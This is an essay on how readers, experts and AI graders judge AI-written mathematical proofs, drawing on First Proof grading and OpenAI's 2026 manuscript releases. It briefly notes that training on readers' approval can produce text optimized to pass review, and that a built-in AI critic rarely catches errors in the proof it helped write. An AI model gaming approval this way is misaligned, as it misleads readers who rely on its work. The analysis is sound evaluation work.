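Selecting from several attempts can push the ratio towards 1. Suppose an AI system makes four attempts at each problem, and the reader goes through them until one looks right. For half the problems all four attempts are correct, and for the other half all four are wrong. If the imaginary non-expert's verdicts are independent, they will accept a wrong attempt on 94% of the problems in the second half, because the chance of rejecting all four is 0.5⁴. Acceptance then raises the probability that a proof is correct from 50% to only 52%. For the imaginary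 expert, the probability that an accepted proof is correct falls from 95% with one attempt to 84% with four. With enough attempts, a and f both approach 1, and the formula gives the base rate.

People do this whenever they ask a chatbot to try again until they are satisfied. Training on readers' approval can have a similar effect, even if no one intends it.

AI graders have the same problem when they help write the proof. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, companies and academics now use additional language models to check a model's work and prompt it to keep trying. *RMA*, for example, describes a system that counts a problem as solved only when its own critic raises no serious objection. This should improve the proofs, but a reader who runs the same critic on the finished proof will usually get a clean report whether or not the proof is correct.

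### When a non-expert's verdict is enough

How sure a reader has to be depends on what happens if the proof is wrong. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong proof and G the gain from accepting a correct one, both compared with not accepting. Accepting is worthwhile when

(p / (1 − p)) × (a / f) > L / G

With a base rate of 50%, the left side is 1.6 for the imaginary non-expert and 18 for the expert. If a wrong acceptance costs nine times what a correct one gains, the non-expert shouldn't rely on their own verdict, but the expert's is good enough. At a base rate of 90% the figures are about 14 and 162, so the non-expert's verdict would do too. (So would no verdict at all, nearly, since the odds start at 9.)

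Nobody will know these numbers exactly for a real proof, but the inequality implies that an expert has to check when there is no formal proof, accepting a wrong proof would have serious consequences, and the reader's false acceptance rate is likely to be high. That rate will be high if finding the likely errors takes knowledge of the subject, or if someone has optimized the text for approval. A very high base rate of correct proofs can make up for a reader who misses errors, but only if it applies to proofs like the one at hand. A system's record on competition problems is weak evidence that its proof of a famous conjecture is correct.

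Readers can't tell from their confidence how often they accept flawed proofs, because an error they miss doesn't lower their confidence. A better test is to try to justify each step of the proof. If the only justification a reader can give for an important step is that the proof calls it well known, an expert needs to judge the proof.

Non-experts can fairly often judge a proof without an expert's help. They can accept a theorem that has a formal proof if specialists have already read the formal statement. They can check a proof that uses only mathematics they know, in which case they count as experts for that proof. They can also reject a proof in a field they barely understand if they find a necessary step that fails for a simple example. When little depends on the answer, as when a student wants a rough idea of why a theorem holds, a provisional verdict may be enough.

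### How often mathematicians agree

The reliability of experts also has to be tested. Weber's 2008 study and Inglis and Alcock's experiment had five arguments in common and included a combined total of 20 research mathematicians.

| Argument | Weber: valid / invalid / undecided | Inglis and Alcock: valid / invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (a), many errors | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 12 |
| Proof (b), the valid one | 7 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 5 |
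| Proof (c), no reason for the key step | 2 / 5 / 1 | 5 / 7 |
| Proof (d), argues for the converse | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 12 |
| Infinitely many primes, false claim | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 12 |
| Integral of 1/x | not used | 6 / 6 |

Nobody accepted any of the three arguments with clear mistakes, so there were no false acceptances in 60 verdicts. Even if all 60 verdicts were independent, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 5%. The arguments were also only a few lines long and needed only elementary number theory. The result is good evidence that mathematicians catch obvious mistakes in short proofs, but it doesn't show how many they would miss in a 40-page proof in analysis.

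The mathematicians disagreed much more about arguments without a clear mistake. Six of the 20 rejected Proof (b), which Selden and Selden had classed as valid. The only one in Weber's study to reject it objected to the awkward wording of its first three lines. One of the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study said it had most of the ingredients, but not in the right order.

Weber's mathematicians all knew the theorem that would fill the gap in Proof (c), but they disagreed about whether the student was allowed to assume it. One judged the proof invalid, reasoning that a teacher wouldn't set the problem to students who already had the theorem. Another accepted the proof as correct mathematics but thought that students who hadn't yet proved the theorem shouldn't rely on it. A third wouldn't decide without knowing what the course had covered.

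The argument that split Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians six to six was about calculus. For any power k other than −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant. If the constant is chosen to make this (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), the formula approaches ln x as k approaches −1. The argument's conclusion, that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant, is true.

One mathematician who discussed this argument wanted to know how it defined the exponential function and the logarithm. Textbooks often define the logarithm as this integral and then prove the limits that the argument uses, so the reasoning could be circular. "I bet it works", she said, but the text didn't make its starting point clear. Another called it "probably valid" but worried about the calculus hidden in the phrase "by properties of e". The argument also assumes, without giving a reason, that the limit of the integrals is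 the integral of the limit, which is true here but not always.

Inglis and Alcock suggest that such disagreements may arise because some readers saw a problem that others missed, or because mathematicians have different standards for how much a proof can leave out. A short conversation should resolve the first kind of disagreement but might not resolve the second.

Mathematicians also disagreed substantially in a larger survey, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), which asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. This suggests differing standards, because there is no obvious reason for applied mathematicians to be worse at reading first-year calculus. But those who rejected the argument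 were more confident than those who accepted it, which would make sense if some of them had noticed a specific fault.

Such disputes may be unusual, since researchers who study disagreement tend to choose borderline arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed about two that relied on a picture or a computer, but there was strong consensus that the more typical proofs were valid. They also knew that many colleagues might not share their view of the unusual ones.

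Mathematicians' evaluations of a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, each attributed to either a mathematician or an undergraduate. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the attribution. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study had said much the same about themselves, mostly because they expect a student to justify more. It is unclear which standard mathematicians would apply to an AI system, which can write like a colleague but make mistakes that no colleague would.

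When two experts disagree about a proof, it helps a non-expert to ask whether the critic thinks a step is *false* or only wants more explanation. The author has to change the proof if the step is false, but can otherwise just add the explanation, probably without affecting the theorem.

Experts miss errors in longer proofs, as the judges' disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus showed. They also skip checking when they trust a result. One of Weber's mathematicians admitted to reading research papers without reading the proofs, and to probably just believing a published proof in an unfamiliar field. An expert's having read a paper may therefore be weaker evidence that its proofs are correct than it seems.

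### First Proof and the price of a verdict

First Proof is the best record of what it takes for specialists to grade AI proofs properly. It ran an informal round in February 2026 and a controlled one in June.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10, from the organizers' own research | 10, from mathematicians in a range of fields |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wanted to take part | The organizers, without human help during a run |
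| Who judged the proofs | Mathematicians in an online discussion | 30 specialists, two or three per solution |
| Outcome | 2 of 10 correct in the organizers' own tests | 7 of 10 passed by at least one of four systems |

According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models in the organizers' own February tests gave confident proofs for all ten problems. Only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. If 20% of proofs are correct, as in those tests, a proof that the imaginary non-expert accepts has a 29% chance of being correct.

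OpenAI also entered an internal model in February, with feedback from human experts. OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the model's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a solution OpenAI had thought likely to be correct was reassessed after criticism. So the company's experts had accepted at least one proof too early.

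Abouzaid and colleagues modeled their June review on journal peer review. They gave the AI solutions random animal names, so referees couldn't tell which system had written them. Each referee wrote a separate report and could consult the others only to clarify the mathematics. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution.

A solution with an error passed only if the referee judged that a mathematician from the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. Such a solution needed only "minor revisions." This rule is reasonable for specialists, but a non-expert might not be able to find an error in a passing solution, let alone fix it.

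The referees' reports show how much work the grading took. In one solution to a computability problem, a referee called the overview of the rest of the proof, given partway through, misleading at best and possibly just false, although all the technical details were correct. A non-expert who relied on the overview would have learned the wrong argument. In a geometry solution, a referee flagged an unclear step that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A probability solution relied on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work, but the lemma didn't seem to appear in the works cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it.

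The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions, which comes to about a day and a half of one referee's time per solution. No solution could be longer than 12 pages. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for $117 in total, and needed less than six hours for the nine that the organizers timed. It got four or five of the problems right. The best system, ProofCouncil, got six or seven right and cost $3,186.

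By October, the best system in First Proof's next round had solved nine of ten problems. If nine in ten proofs were correct, a proof the non-expert accepted would have a 94% chance of being correct, compared with 29% at February's rate, even though the non-expert would be no better at reading proofs.

### Ten results in August and 722 manuscripts in October

On August 1, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each result in Lean. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at an existing model's prices.

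Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reviews of the ten chapters and found no confirmed error in any main result. That is reassuring, but they had helped produce the collection of reviews they were assessing. Three chapters had only one review each, and many reviewers hadn't worked through every estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish confirmed errors from gaps that nobody has filled, omissions that a reader could easily fill, and parts that nobody has checked deeply enough to judge. Most reviews of AI proofs would be more useful if they made these distinctions.

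The eighth chapter, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, shows why. The conjecture is about how large a convex shape can be if its center of mass is the only grid point inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because the written proof compressed several steps in the analysis too much to verify independently. Neither found a mistake. The result also has a Lean certificate, so the second reviewer's reservation is mainly about the written argument, provided that the formal statement expresses the result correctly.

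Later research gave some of the theorems a different kind of support. In the seventh chapter, OpenAI proves that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find a point of an n-dimensional grid whose distance from a given point is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible. A researcher named Song later proved the same for a much looser factor, close to n^(1/8). If the looser task is too hard, the tighter one must be too, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's as long as the definitions and assumptions match. Seeing this doesn't require reading OpenAI's proof. A non-expert can't check Song's proof either, but can notice that a second result supports the first.

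Experts also found citation problems, which Lean doesn't check for. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in the nearly 250 pages used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade.

The October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, so readers saw only a selection. If OpenAI chose well, the base rate among the manuscripts is much higher than among all the model's attempts. If it chose partly by what looked convincing, some of the selection effect described above will also be present.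 According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how the selection affected the results.

The three withdrawals came within a day, and OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors, but Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, which isn't an error rate because it includes only problems found within days, when hardly anyone had read the collection. The three withdrawals also weren't separate failures, since they all came from the same sign error.

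Reading the rest has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, and that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean check. Another mathematician found even the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, said some of the texts were AI garbage and would probably have gone straight into the trash if a stranger had emailed them.

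A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the manuscript on a favorite problem and couldn't understand it. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, the response described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. An AI grader's dismissal doesn't show that a proof is wrong, especially when a stronger model wrote it, so Lee had no quick way to tell whether the result was correct.

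### Can experts keep up, and do they need to?

At First Proof's pace, reviewing 722 manuscripts would take one person about 1,100 working days, or more than four years. That is probably an underestimate, since many research papers are longer than 12 pages.

DeMillo and Lipton argue that unread proofs on this scale overwhelm human attention. They think people don't yet have good reason to believe a proof that nobody has time to read, even if every step is right. In The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group that opposes work with commercial AI companies, rejects the claim that the October release advances mathematics at all and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It objects partly to who decides what mathematicians should spend their time on, and more accurate proofs wouldn't resolve that objection.

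Others expect the need for expert reading to shrink as models improve and more proofs come with formal versions. One form of this view is Miranda's proposal that software should check the proof while people check the statement. The formula supports this view on the narrow question of correctness, because better models raise p and a formal proof brings f close to zero for the formal statement. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong example. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, although its 17 million lines of code were far too many for anyone to read.

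Better models don't remove the problem for proofs that exist only in prose. If 99% of the 722 manuscripts were correct, about seven would still be wrong, and nobody would know which. A mathematician who builds on one of the seven may lose months. The remaining errors would probably also be harder to find, because the easy ones would have been removed first, and readers who rarely find errors tend to stop looking. The easiest remedy is to formalize more of the proofs, or at least to direct human checkers first to those without a formal version. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts before the rest.

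The two sides are also discussing different tasks. A computer can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem is new, whom it should credit and whether anyone can use the idea elsewhere. They could do that work faster if they didn't also have to look for sign errors.

### Amateurs with an AI proof

An amateur who sends a mathematician an AI proof is asking for perhaps a day and a half of work. Journals are already complaining about a flood of plausible AI papers and proofs whose errors even mathematicians struggle to spot, according to a New York Times article, *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026).

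The sender should first find out whether the problem is still open. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers Bloom had missed, which was useful but didn't solve any open problems. Amateurs can also ask a model to search for earlier solutions before asking it for a proof. They should also compare the proof with the exact wording of the problem, in case it relies on a loophole like the one in Erdős problem 728.

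In First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues asked members of the public who tried its extra problems in the summer of 2026 to post a complete transcript of their exchanges with the AI, showing everything that a person had contributed. They also asked for a record of the computing used. The transcript is useful for checking as well as for credit, because it shows whether the proof was the first attempt or the fortieth. A reader should trust the fortieth less if somebody rejected the others only because of how they looked.

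A formal proof saves the recipient the most time, as long as the sender puts the formal statement and the list of axioms at the top. Without one, the sender should say which steps they checked personally, which they took from the AI, and which citations they looked up. It also helps to ask only about the step that seems hardest, since AI proofs often pass over that step. A specialist may be willing to spend ten minutes on a single lemma, and if it is false, neither of them has to read the rest of the proof.
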